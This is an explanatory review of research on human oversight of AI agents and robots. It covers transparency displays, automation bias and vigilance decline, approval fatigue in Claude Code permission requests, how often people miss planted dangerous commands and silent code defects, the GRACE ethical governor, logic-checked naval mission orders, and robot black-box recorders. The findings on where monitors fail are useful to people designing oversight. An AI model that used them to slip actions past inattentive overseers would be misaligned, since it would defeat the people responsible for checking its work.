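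The most basic display showed only the plan, for example "A1 sector search on friendly boat". The next added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, in a text box and a wheel-shaped diagram. The fullest display also listed what the agent was unsure about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | All decisions correct |
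|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Bhaskara reports the percentages for the two fuller displays and their gains over the basic one, and the first row is calculated from those figures. The last column is an average of the two rates, weighted to reflect five right recommendations for every three wrong ones. A participant who always accepted Plan A would have been correct in 62.5% of missions, and people who saw only the plan did little better.

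Showing uncertainty hardly changed how often people accepted good plans, but it raised correct rejections by 14 percentage points. Bhaskara attributes this to operators being encouraged to question the recommendation. Participants took no longer to decide with the fuller displays, and Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload. Participants also trusted the agent's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the most basic one.

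These results support the use of a readable decision log, but the experiment favoured it in two ways. The reasons on the screen were always accurate, so the participants had the equivalent of a faithful log. The agent was also wrong in three missions out of eight, and each mission required a decision, so nobody had to stay alert through hours in which nothing went wrong.

### When more information did not help

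Bhaskara reviewed five such studies, including Mercado's. The review is narrative and does not pool the results statistically, which would have been difficult because each study put different information into its "high transparency" display. Operators generally performed better when they saw an agent's reasons, but showing them further information as well had mixed effects.

The clearest example of harm comes from a study by Wright and colleagues, in which participants guided a convoy through a simulated city. The agent's basic message was "Change to convoy path recommended". A fuller version added the reason, "Activity in area: Dense Fog", and participants who saw it accepted fewer wrong recommendations. The longest version also stated that the report was an hour old. Most of the benefit then disappeared, and participants did not do significantly better than those who had seen no reason.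 The display gave them no way to tell whether the fog was still there.

Decision logs normally include timestamps, and an investigator would want to know how old the fog report was. But a supervisor may do better with a display that omits the timestamp, or one that uses it to work out whether the report is probably still accurate.

Participants in the same study rated the most effective display the least usable. They also trusted the agent least with that display, although only the difference from the longest version was statistically significant. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an interface for unmanned vehicles, similarly found that people performed better when the interface showed uncertainty, but seemed to find it less usable. A hospital that chose its robot's display by asking nurses which one they preferred could therefore pick a less effective one.

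Predictions produced mixed results too. In an earlier experiment by Wright's group, participants planned routes for a team of soldiers with a robot. Those who saw the reasons used less fuel than those with only basic information, but those who also saw predicted consequences used more than those who saw the reasons alone. Selkowitz and colleagues, by contrast, found that predicted outcomes improved participants' understanding of a robot's situation, but that adding uncertainty to the predictions did not improve it further. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) likewise reports that displaying uncertainty did not further increase operators' trust, though greater transparency did not necessarily increase their workload.

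The evidence supports showing a supervisor the proposed action and the main reason for it. Whether to add predictions, uncertainty or the age of the data depends on the task, and a designer would have to test each one by counting errors.

### Automation bias and vigilance decline

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. Suppose the hospital robot asks a nurse for permission to pass a patient. The log entry lists 1.5 metres of free floor, which is enough under Rule 12, but the laser has missed a thin drip stand that the patient is pulling. The entry is consistent, so a nurse who judges the request by the entry alone will say yes, even though a glance down the corridor would reveal the stand. A longer entry would not help, and might make the nurse more likely to defer because it looks more thorough.

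Vigilance decline means that people get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them. Suppose a fault in the planner makes the robot ask to pass even though the log entry shows a gap of 0.6 metres, which is too narrow. The nurse would probably notice the number at the start of a shift, but after sixty sensible requests in a row, the nurse may press "approve" without reading the entry.

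The nurse has full access to the log in both cases. A second source of evidence would help against automation bias, while fewer requests or shorter periods of watching would help against vigilance decline. A more reliable robot may also be harder to supervise. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of research in which people monitored reliable automation less closely and became less able to step in when it failed.

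### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, was 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the problem as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

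Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve them, and a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Finding out what users miss requires planting a command that they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

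The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with declining vigilance, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic published the study to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check. The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than developers working on their own code, so real users may do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do several times better to be a dependable safeguard. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

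Users behave differently when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, so the figure doesn't measure what share of bad plans users catch, but it suggests that they read the plans. Plans arrive less often than permission requests and describe something the user has an opinion about. For a supervisor with limited attention, one question about the robot's route for the afternoon may be more useful than forty about individual stops.

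Many users also choose to skip approval requests. In June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving certain shell commands in advance, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an earlier Anthropic study of how users' oversight of an agent changes with experience. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used the tool about 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to move from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. This can be a sensible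 way to supervise, but it misses errors that appear normal to the user.

Other kinds of agents also depend on human attention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An organisation that chose an agent by its accuracy score alone could therefore have to review about a third more work than necessary.

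### Looking for errors in an agent's work

Two studies from 2026 tested whether people find errors when they have plenty of material to inspect and are supposed to be checking it.

Dissanayake and colleagues gave each of 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent to help. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic checks. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%.

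Participants' confidence had almost no relation to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Programming skill also helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

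In two further tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after such a failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group is very small, but if the pattern holds, a visible failure makes a supervisor more careful for only a short time.

The successful participants also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A hospital could not tell whether its nurses were supervising the robot by counting the buttons they pressed.

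In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of the trace from a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The trace lists every planned step and action, with summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants used the existing display while running several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. Another participant, who was ordering food, believed a log entry saying that the agent had added three items to the cart, although the browser showed two.

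The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy plus a list of the agent's assumptions. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks differed, but participants' comments help explain the results. Several accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable, and a flowchart makes a sequence of steps look reasonable even if the agent carried one of them out badly.

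For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist and assumptions into a new display and linked each item to the part of the trace that supported it. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old display and 37 of 48 with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but rejected two correct answers with the old one and none with the new one. Catching an error took them 230 seconds with the new display, down from 271. However, when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

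With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is still a concern, because a supervisor who feels sure has little reason to ask anyone else. The checklist's green ticks may have contributed, because the display showed a tick whenever the agent's own trace recorded a requirement as met, even if the trace was wrong.

People outside the laboratory seem to check even less closely. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described their oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb rather than full review. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Adding a supervisor therefore does not guarantee better decisions, even if the supervisor can see everything.

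### What an air traffic controller can do

In most of these experiments, people could only accept or reject what the machine offered, but supervisors in established professions have more choices. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general framework for human oversight and applies it to air traffic control, where software predicts aircraft paths, warns of possible collisions and recommends ways to avoid them. The paper lists six things a controller can do with a recommendation. Its hospital examples are invented.

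| Option | Air traffic controller | Nurse supervising the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Follows the recommendation | Lets the robot wait |
| Override | Uses their own judgement instead | Sends it round by the east corridor |
| Modify | Adjusts part of the solution | Lets it wait for two minutes at most |
| Verify | Asks a pilot, a supervisor or ground staff | Asks a colleague in the corridor what is there |
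| Disable | Switches off a function and works manually | Turns off passing on that corridor for the day |
| Escalate | Calls technical support or logs the problem for later | Flags the entry for mission control |

A symbolic log is especially useful for modifying a decision. A nurse can change a waiting time or a destination because each has a name and a value in the log.

Verification is the best answer to automation bias because it brings in evidence from outside the machine. Controllers compare the software's predictions with radar, flight strips (slips that carry each flight's details) and reports from ground staff. The programmers who tested the agent's code on their own examples did the same. The nurse who asks a colleague about the corridor would learn about the drip stand, which the log would not show.

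Gaube and colleagues also argue that a supervisor can succeed only if the relevant information is available and the supervisor notices it and interprets it correctly. The supervisor must then have the authority and skill to act, and an action that is possible in the time left. Access to a decision log meets only the first condition. A nurse might see at once that the robot is about to make a mistake but lack permission to turn off a function, or might see it two seconds too late.

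The air traffic example illustrates the framework but does not test it, so it gives no figures for how often controllers choose each option or how many errors they catch. It does include a remedy for overload that the software studies lack. Control room supervisors monitor how busy each controller is and can split a sector of airspace between two people when it becomes too crowded. A hospital could similarly assign a second nurse, or run fewer robots at once, when requests arrive faster than one person can read them.

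## Ethical rules written in logic: GRACE and the Naval Postgraduate School's mission orders

A nurse who sends the hospital robot through the east corridor changes one delivery. An ethics board would rather change the rule that made the robot wait, and would want to know which later decisions that would affect. The board can do this only if the rule is a separate, readable part of the system and controls what the system does.

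Two research projects write ethical rules for AI systems in logic. GRACE, developed mainly at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, places a small set of moral rules between an AI agent and its actions and applies them to each new situation. The Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, writes the rules into a robot's mission orders, so that people and software can check them before launch.

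### The three parts of GRACE

In most AI agents, a single function π turns the agent's internal state b into an action, a = π(b). This function mixes what the agent has learned about reaching its goal with what it has learned about acceptable conduct. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "flattening problem". If π is a neural network, a person who objects to an action has no rule to point to.

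GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt, divides the work into three steps:

1. The Moral Module takes the latest observation and derives Φ, the set of permitted kinds of action.
2. The Decision-Making Module, which wraps the original AI agent, proposes a concrete action that fits Φ and serves the agent's goal.
3. The Guard compares the proposal with Φ and either lets it through or sends it back.

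The Moral Module uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Its rules cover kinds of action, such as "report a risk of harm", rather than single steps, such as dialling a number. The same phone call could report a risk or give away a secret, depending on who answers, so the Guard has to determine what kind of action each step is. Jahn and colleagues accept that in some settings this check can only be probabilistic.

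The rules form a "reason theory" ⟨R, D, <⟩, adapted from the philosopher John Horty. R is the set of fact types that can count as reasons, such as "X is private information". D is a set of default rules, each of which links a fact to a kind of action and holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. < is the ordering of the rules by strength. The hospital robot's Rule 4, "meet the deadline if Rule 12 allows it", has a priority built into its wording. In GRACE that priority would be a separate line, which a reviewer could reverse without rewriting either rule.

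An outside authority called the Moral Advisor corrects the agent. This can be a human overseer or an expert committee, so an ethics board could fill the role. In each correction, the advisor states that the agent's action was wrong, what kind of action it should have taken instead, and which fact is the reason.

### The therapy assistant

Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with an imaginary therapy assistant built on a language model, adding that they do not mean to endorse such a product. It starts with two rules:

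- Privacy: if X is private information, protect X.
- Wishes: if the patient expresses a wish X, follow it. This rule outranks privacy.

A patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The Moral Module classifies the patient's location as private, which triggers the privacy rule. The patient has not asked for anything, so the rule on wishes does not apply. The only permitted kind of action is to protect the location. Calling for help would disclose it, so the agent does nothing, and the Guard confirms that this does not disclose the location.

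Every part has worked as designed, but the patient gets no help because, as the record shows, no rule mentions harm. The Moral Advisor objects that the agent should have reported the risk, since harm was foreseeable. The module then checks whether reporting was in the permitted set, which would have put the agent and the Guard at fault. It was not, so the module revises its own theory. It adds a third rule, "if harm X is foreseeable, report X", and ranks it above every rule that applied in the criticised case, which here is only the privacy rule.

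In the next scenario, the patient sends the same message with a request not to intervene, so all three rules apply. Reporting conflicts with privacy, but the correction gives reporting priority. Reporting also conflicts with the patient's wish, and because the theory does not rank those two rules, the module lets the agent choose either action.

| | First message, original rules | Second message, after the correction | Second message, if reporting also outranks wishes |
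|---|---|---|---|
| Facts found | Location is private | Location is private; patient wants no intervention; harm is foreseeable | The same three facts |
| Conflicts | None | Reporting defeats privacy; reporting and wishes are unranked | Reporting defeats both |
| Permitted | Protect the location | Report the risk or follow the wish | Report the risk |
| Action | None | Agent's choice; in the example, it calls for help | Agent calls for help |

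The last column extends the published example by one step and follows from the same update procedure. If the agent had respected the wish and the Advisor had objected, the module would have ranked reporting above every rule that applied, which in this case would have included the rule about wishes.

A reviewer should contest the absence of a line in the middle column ranking reporting against the patient's wishes. The log is explicit until this hardest choice, which a neural network makes for reasons GRACE does not record. In the example, the agent calls for help because this best serves its goal of giving appropriate therapy. An agent with the goal of keeping patients in conversation might not call. A board that looked only at actions would see a good outcome and overlook the missing ranking, so it should ask for every entry in which the permitted set contains conflicting options.

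If the board fills the gap by ranking reporting above a person's wishes, that ranking applies to every foreseeable harm, even when an adult plans to get drunk at a wedding and asks the assistant to keep quiet about it. If the board meant the rule to cover only threats to life, it has to define the triggering fact more narrowly. It could test a revision by applying the new rules to the facts stored from old cases and listing the verdicts that change. This would be far easier than replaying Claude's route planning for Perseverance, because once the facts are fixed, the verdict depends only on a few lines of logic.

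### What the GRACE researchers have tested

Jahn and colleagues say the example shows how GRACE lets stakeholders "understand, contest, and refine agent behavior". It does show that the steps fit together, but the researchers worked it out on paper, with no patients, therapists or board members taking part.

They also report two proof-of-concept programs, one for language models and one for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They leave the main measurements to future work: how much the moral rules reduce performance and increase computing time, how reliably agents follow them in new situations, and whether real overseers can give usable advice and get good justifications back.

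The reinforcement-learning version began with *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), which places an agent in a small world with a bridge. The agent may meet a person crossing the bridge, a person drowning, both or neither. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), a moral judge can tell the agent that it ranked two duties in the wrong order, after which it puts the rescue first. The method rests on the claim that the agent's reasoning will then match the judge's feedback in every future situation with the same morally relevant facts. This guarantee is useful to an ethics board because one correction covers a whole class of cases, but it depends on the agent recognising that the facts are the same.

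### A risk score in place of reasons

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, take a different approach. They trained a small language model on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Given a description of a robot's task, the model estimates the probability p that the task is unsafe. The governor converts this into a risk score:

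R = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − max(p, 1 − p)) + 0.2 Var(p, 1 − p)

The second term is largest when the model is unsure, and the third is the variance of the two probabilities. If R is below a threshold τ, the robot carries out the task. Otherwise it moves its arm to a safe position. For p = 0.9, the score is 0.54 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.59.

The second and third terms of the formula can both be calculated from p, and R always rises when p rises. Any threshold on R is therefore equivalent to some threshold on p, so the formula's three terms give the governor no more information than p alone.

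Suppose this governor controlled the hospital robot with a threshold of 0.5 and scored "pass the patient on the left" at 0.59. A board that considered passing acceptable could raise the threshold to 0.6, but this would also permit every other task that scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The board could not find out whether the score reflected the patient's frailty, the narrow gap or a quirk of the wording, and it would have no equivalent of Rule 12 to amend.

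The model classified about 73% of the 2,782 test descriptions correctly. It missed 419 of the 1,285 unsafe ones, or about a third, and wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones. During training, its error rose on new examples while falling on the training examples, a sign that it was memorising them. The researchers describe the governor as a conservative safety filter, which is hard to reconcile with its missing a third of the unsafe descriptions. They tested it on descriptions of simulated robot-arm tasks, not on a physical robot.

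These weaknesses are at least measurable, and nobody has published comparable figures for GRACE. GRACE gives an ethics board more to dispute, but that does not show it would prevent more harm.

### From onboard reasoning to mission orders

In the mid-1990s, the Naval Postgraduate School's underwater robot Phoenix derived its actions from facts and general rules written in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) recall in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a report produced with the defence company Raytheon, that Phoenix performed well. But the school gave up the approach because nobody could prove, in general, that such a program was correct for a given mission. The school's next robot, Aries, followed a fixed graph of steps, and the researchers could check its missions by going through every possible outcome.

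Their worry about Phoenix applies to GRACE too, though less so while the theory is small. The therapy assistant has three types of fact, each either present or absent, so a board could read the verdicts for all eight combinations in an afternoon. Twenty types of fact would make more than a million combinations, and verdicts also depend on details such as what the patient wishes for. But GRACE can respond to a situation that nobody planned for, while a fixed graph covers only the outcomes its author thought of.

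The school writes its orders in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), a structured format that both officers and machines can read. A mission consists of goals. Each goal ends in success, failure or an exception, which means the robot has broken a constraint or is about to. The orders name the next goal for each outcome. A slide presentation in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman and Blais, 2020) includes part of a mission to rescue a sailor who has fallen overboard. If the launch succeeds, the robot travels to the search area. If the launch fails or breaks a constraint, the robot diagnoses the fault. When the robot reaches the area, it tracks the sailor if it has found them and otherwise searches.

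A mission of five goals has at most 3⁵ = 243 sequences of outcomes, because each goal can end in three ways and the mission has no loops. A person can rehearse the important sequences by playing the robot's part and entering "succeed", "fail" or "constraint" after each goal. The project also has a Python program that can test every sequence and detect loops.

### Checking orders before launch

Well-formed orders can still be inconsistent or incomplete. To check for this, the researchers built a Mission Execution Ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things, such as missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, and how they can relate to each other. Under its rules, for example, a mission must start with exactly one goal, a constraint on the whole mission applies to every goal in it, and a vehicle can perform a mission only if it can achieve all the goals and recognise when any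 constraint is at risk.

Software converts the orders into three-part statements, such as "Launch / has next on success / Transit". A program called a reasoner then draws inferences from these statements and checks them for contradictions. For instance, the ontology treats success and failure as mutually exclusive, so the reasoner would flag an outcome that counted as both.

Missing permissions are harder to find. This type of reasoner treats anything the orders leave out as unknown, not false, so it finds no contradiction in orders to attack that never mention the commander's permission. Somebody has to write a query that checks for the missing permission.

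The Naval Postgraduate School's project website, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, publishes three queries for each mission. They list every goal with its branches, find the starting goal, and find any goal that can lead back to itself. The site leaves for future work the queries that would confirm that necessary ethical constraints are present. The published queries can catch badly structured orders, but a person still has to notice unethical ones.

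Brutzman and colleagues give that job to the officer in charge, who should be able to say, "Yes, I understand and approve this human-robot mission." If the officer cannot follow the orders well enough to say so, the researchers take that as a sign the orders need more work.

### The hospital ship

In the hardest of the project's four example missions, armed unmanned vessels are guarding a group of ships when an enemy makes a nearby hospital ship appear to be transmitting a warship's signals. In one version of the orders, the vessels counterattack as soon as they detect a threat, so they attack the hospital ship, which is a war crime. In the other version, they must first identify the source and get a human's permission to use lethal force.

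The table is a simplified version of the second set of orders, with the goals reworded and some of the branches invented.

| Goal | On success | On failure | On exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect hostile signals | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2. Establish that the source is a foe | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3. Get the commander to confirm this and permit an attack | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 4. Attack with proportionate force | 6 | 5 | 5 |
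| 5. Report, and search for the real attacker | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6. Return | End | Abort | Abort |

The robot picks up the false signals and moves to goal 2, where it compares the signals with other evidence, such as the hospital ship's known position. If the comparison shows that the signals are false, goal 2 fails, and the robot reports the threat and looks for whoever sent them. If the robot is fooled, it has to ask the commander, who can check with the hospital ship and refuse.

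Suppose a typing error in one cell made success at goal 2 lead to goal 4. The orders would still have one starting goal, no loops and a next step for every outcome, and all three published queries would return normal-looking results. Detecting the missing permission would require a query for routes that reach goal 4 without success at goal 3. That query would return the route 1–2–4, and the commander could correct the cell before launch.

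### When communications fail

A supervisor who discovers a mistake like this can often stop a robot on land, but at sea, distance or enemy jamming may cut the link before anyone notices. The robot will then keep following the faulty orders, so the last reliable chance to correct them is before launch.

Advance checking also settles what happens when the commander does not answer. If goal 3 has a deadline and it passes without an answer, the goal fails and the robot does not attack. The table shows this rule, so a board could debate it without knowing anything about the robot's software. For a rescue mission, the board might prefer the opposite rule, so that a robot that loses contact keeps tracking a lifeboat.

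If a robot sinks after losing contact, its log is lost too, and its orders may be the only evidence of what it was supposed to do. If the robot returns, its results are in the same language as its orders, so an analyst can compare the two goal by goal. Brutzman and colleagues also propose digitally signing orders and recording them in a shared ledger. If an enemy captured a robot and used it to attack a neutral ship, investigators could show that the fleet had never issued that order.

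Brutzman and colleagues weaken this protection by allowing a human to authorise lethal force in advance and store the permission on the robot. Goal 3 could then succeed without a link, and a query would still find a permission on every route to an attack. A board would need to know when the commander gave the permission and what evidence they had seen.

Most of the evidence for the whole approach comes from simulation. Phoenix and Aries went to sea, but neither had ethical constraints in its software. According to the 2020 report, the researchers still needed to demonstrate the full method on all the missions. The report gives no figures for how many faulty orders the checks catch or how often officers approve orders they have misunderstood.

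### Who supplies the facts

The main objection to both projects is that sound logic applied to a false fact gives a wrong verdict. GRACE's third rule begins "if harm is foreseeable", so the software that interprets messages must first determine whether it is. Suppose a patient writes, "You won't have to worry about me after Friday." A therapist would ask what that meant. If the software finds no risk, the reporting rule never applies, despite its high priority. If it takes "this exam will kill me" literally, the assistant may needlessly send an ambulance and disclose the patient's location.

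False alarms can outnumber real ones even with a good detector, because real danger is rare. If 10 of 10,000 messages come from patients at serious risk, a detector that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce 109 reports, about 100 of them mistaken. The log would show that the rule was applied correctly every time. A detector that missed a third of the dangers, as the risk-score model did on its own test, would leave the rule unused in a third of the cases it was written for.

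GRACE's correction procedure does not solve this problem. If the Moral Advisor complains about the message that mentioned Friday, the module already has the right rule with a high enough priority, so adding the rule again changes nothing. Somebody has to improve the detector, and the therapy example has no step for that.

In the naval missions, the critical fact is that the source is a foe. Brutzman and Blais think machine learning can help identify ships if applied carefully, but should not be used to follow the rules of engagement, which govern when forces may fire. They answer the objection by requiring a human to confirm the identification and remain responsible for the result. They also propose that robots qualify for each type of mission, much as sailors do, through tests in simulation and at sea.

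Because of automation bias, human confirmation helps mainly if the commander brings in outside evidence, for example by radioing the hospital ship. The ontology also depends on human judgement, because somebody has to enter as a fact that a vehicle can recognise a certain constraint. If that entry is wrong, the exception branch will never run.

Jahn and colleagues answer less directly. They allow neural components to help the Guard interpret what it observes, as long as its core remains symbolic, and they acknowledge that the rules can only be as good as the Advisor's feedback. Their stronger argument is that separating the parts makes errors easier to locate. This is true of a false alarm, because the entry "harm is foreseeable" would appear beside a message about an exam and any reader could see the mistake.

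A log that lists only the facts the system found will have no entry for a danger it missed. A better log would list every type of fact the system checked for, including negative results such as "harm foreseeable: no", along with the message each result was based on. The board could then ask clinicians to read a random sample of the "no" entries and estimate how many patients at risk the detector had missed. Without that estimate, the board would not know how often the rules were applied to the people they were meant to protect, even if the rules themselves were sound.

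## Accident investigators: the ethical black box for robots

GRACE's rules and the Naval Postgraduate School's mission orders help people judge a robot's conduct in general, but an accident investigator has to explain one past event, usually without having seen it. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry a recorder for this purpose, like an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store what the robot sensed and the relevant parts of its internal state. They call the box "ethical" because they think it irresponsible to put a robot among people without one.

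### The argument for a recorder

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, fill in the reasoning behind the proposal, which has five steps:

1. Robots that work among untrained people, in homes, schools and hospitals, will have accidents.
2. To prevent a repeat, somebody has to establish what happened and why.
3. Part of the explanation may be what the robot sensed and decided, which bystanders cannot see.
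4. If the robot has no recorder, investigators depend on the manufacturer's goodwill, and the manufacturer may not have the information either.
5. Without a recorder, therefore, nobody can properly investigate the accident or establish who was responsible, and the public is unlikely to trust robots.

There are few figures on robot accidents, so the prediction that there will be more is based on where robots are used. A US government database held 43 accident records since 1984 that mentioned robots. These accidents were industrial, and 29 were fatal. Winfield and colleagues knew that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall only because a newspaper reported it.

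The conclusion is too strong. Witnesses can explain a good deal, as the staged accidents below show, and in their later draft standard the team say only that investigation without the data is "difficult, if not impossible". The claim about public trust is plausible, but it is a prediction too.

The ethical black box was originally meant to record moral reasoning, but the later draft standard requires much less. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), the box should record the internal states of a robot's ethical governor, the component that checks its actions against moral rules, so that an investigator can find out exactly why it made a wrong decision. For GRACE, this would mean storing the facts it found, the rules they triggered and the permitted actions.

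### The 2022 draft standard

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) defines three types of record. A single "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it. A single "data data" record gives the number of entries in the box and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest are "robot data" records, which make up the log.

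The box holds a fixed number of robot data records and overwrites the oldest when it is full. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot's behaviour. But according to the draft, a robot that looked up its own log to answer "why did you just do that?" would break this rule.

The draft suggests a default of recording movements and short-range sensors every two seconds and camera images every ten seconds or less often. The black box records events such as a user's command when they happen. One image every ten seconds, at the size in the draft's example, would fill about 2.7 gigabytes a day. Two seconds is a long gap for some accidents, because a robot moving at one metre per second travels two metres between records.

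The draft includes a sample record for a small wheeled robot, paraphrased here:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and time | 20 April 2022, 16:40:20 |
| Battery level | 255 |
| Wheel angles | Left −175.54, right 102.09 |
| Infrared sensors 1 to 5, and 8 | 0.05 each |
| Infrared sensors 6 and 7 | 0.23 and 0.15 |
| Decision | Code 0020, "obstacle detected" |
| WiFi | Connected, good signal |

Suppose the robot swerved and knocked over a drip stand. An investigator could see from the record that two sensors had different readings from the rest, that the robot chose action 20, and that the stated reason was an obstacle. Action 20 means turning left to avoid an obstacle on the right, but this is explained in a comment printed beside the record, not in the record itself. Each manufacturer chooses its own codes, so the investigator would need the manufacturer's list. The record does not show whether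 the robot considered stopping, which rule it applied, or whether it took the obstacle for a person.

The reason is a short text that a programmer attaches to the decision. *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (Robohub, 2021), Winfield's description of an early version of the software, gives the example [2, 40, "avoid obstacle right"], meaning "turn left by 40 degrees to avoid an obstacle on the right". This reason is faithful if the program makes that turn only when something is on the right. If a neural network chose the turn, the text could be false, like the hospital robot's entry for the stop caused by glare. An investigator can partly check the reason against the sensor readings, and would doubt "obstacle detected" if all eight readings were the same.

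Even this much is optional, so a robot could comply with the draft without logging any decisions. The draft requires only that a robot data record contain a label, a size, the times on the recorder's and the robot's clocks, and a checksum, which is a number that reveals accidental damage to the data. Detecting deliberate changes takes stronger methods, which the worked design covers.

The draft also contains slips that would matter in a real log. The sample record leaves out the robot's clock time, a required field. In a longer example, the command "Run" has the same timestamp as the earlier command "Halt", but appears among records made about eleven seconds later. If someone had been hurt in those eleven seconds, an investigator could not tell whether the robot was still under orders to halt.

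### Staged accidents

The recorder is part of a research project called RoboTIPS, which also stages accidents and has volunteers investigate them. Its first scenario is about Rose, an elderly woman who lives with a care robot. A neighbour finds her on the kitchen floor, and the robot, which should have called for help, is wandering about the flat. In their 2020 paper, Winfield and colleagues work through an imaginary investigation:

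| Question | What the recorder shows | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Why did Rose fall? | Nothing; it has no entry for the fall | She climbed on a chair to reach a cupboard |
| Why did the robot not detect the fall? | It kept losing its connection to the home's hub, and its camera and navigation data contained errors | A cleaner regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which probably damaged its sensors |
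| Why did nobody fix the connection? | The robot had asked for help aloud several times | Rose probably did not understand the problem |
| Why did no other alarm work? | The hub connection was failing | Rose was not wearing her alarm bracelet and was too weak to call out loudly |

The investigators then use why-because analysis, testing each suspected cause by asking whether the outcome would still have happened without it. Rose had forgotten her bracelet, but this did not change the outcome, because the bracelet also sends its alarm through the hub and would have failed even if she had been wearing it. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. One of their recommendations is that a robot with a failing connection should alert an engineer rather than its user.

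The researchers invented both the log and the testimony, so this case explains their method without testing it. Volunteers then acted out the scenario with a real Pepper robot, in a pilot in April 2022 and a full exercise that July. Both times, according to RoboTIPS, two investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. In June 2023, another team investigated a scenario that included a software virus and a robot dog whose behaviour had distressed a girl strongly attached to it. The researchers did not stage the harm, for ethical reasons. The team used testimony and the recorder's data to find the cause of the dog's misbehaviour.

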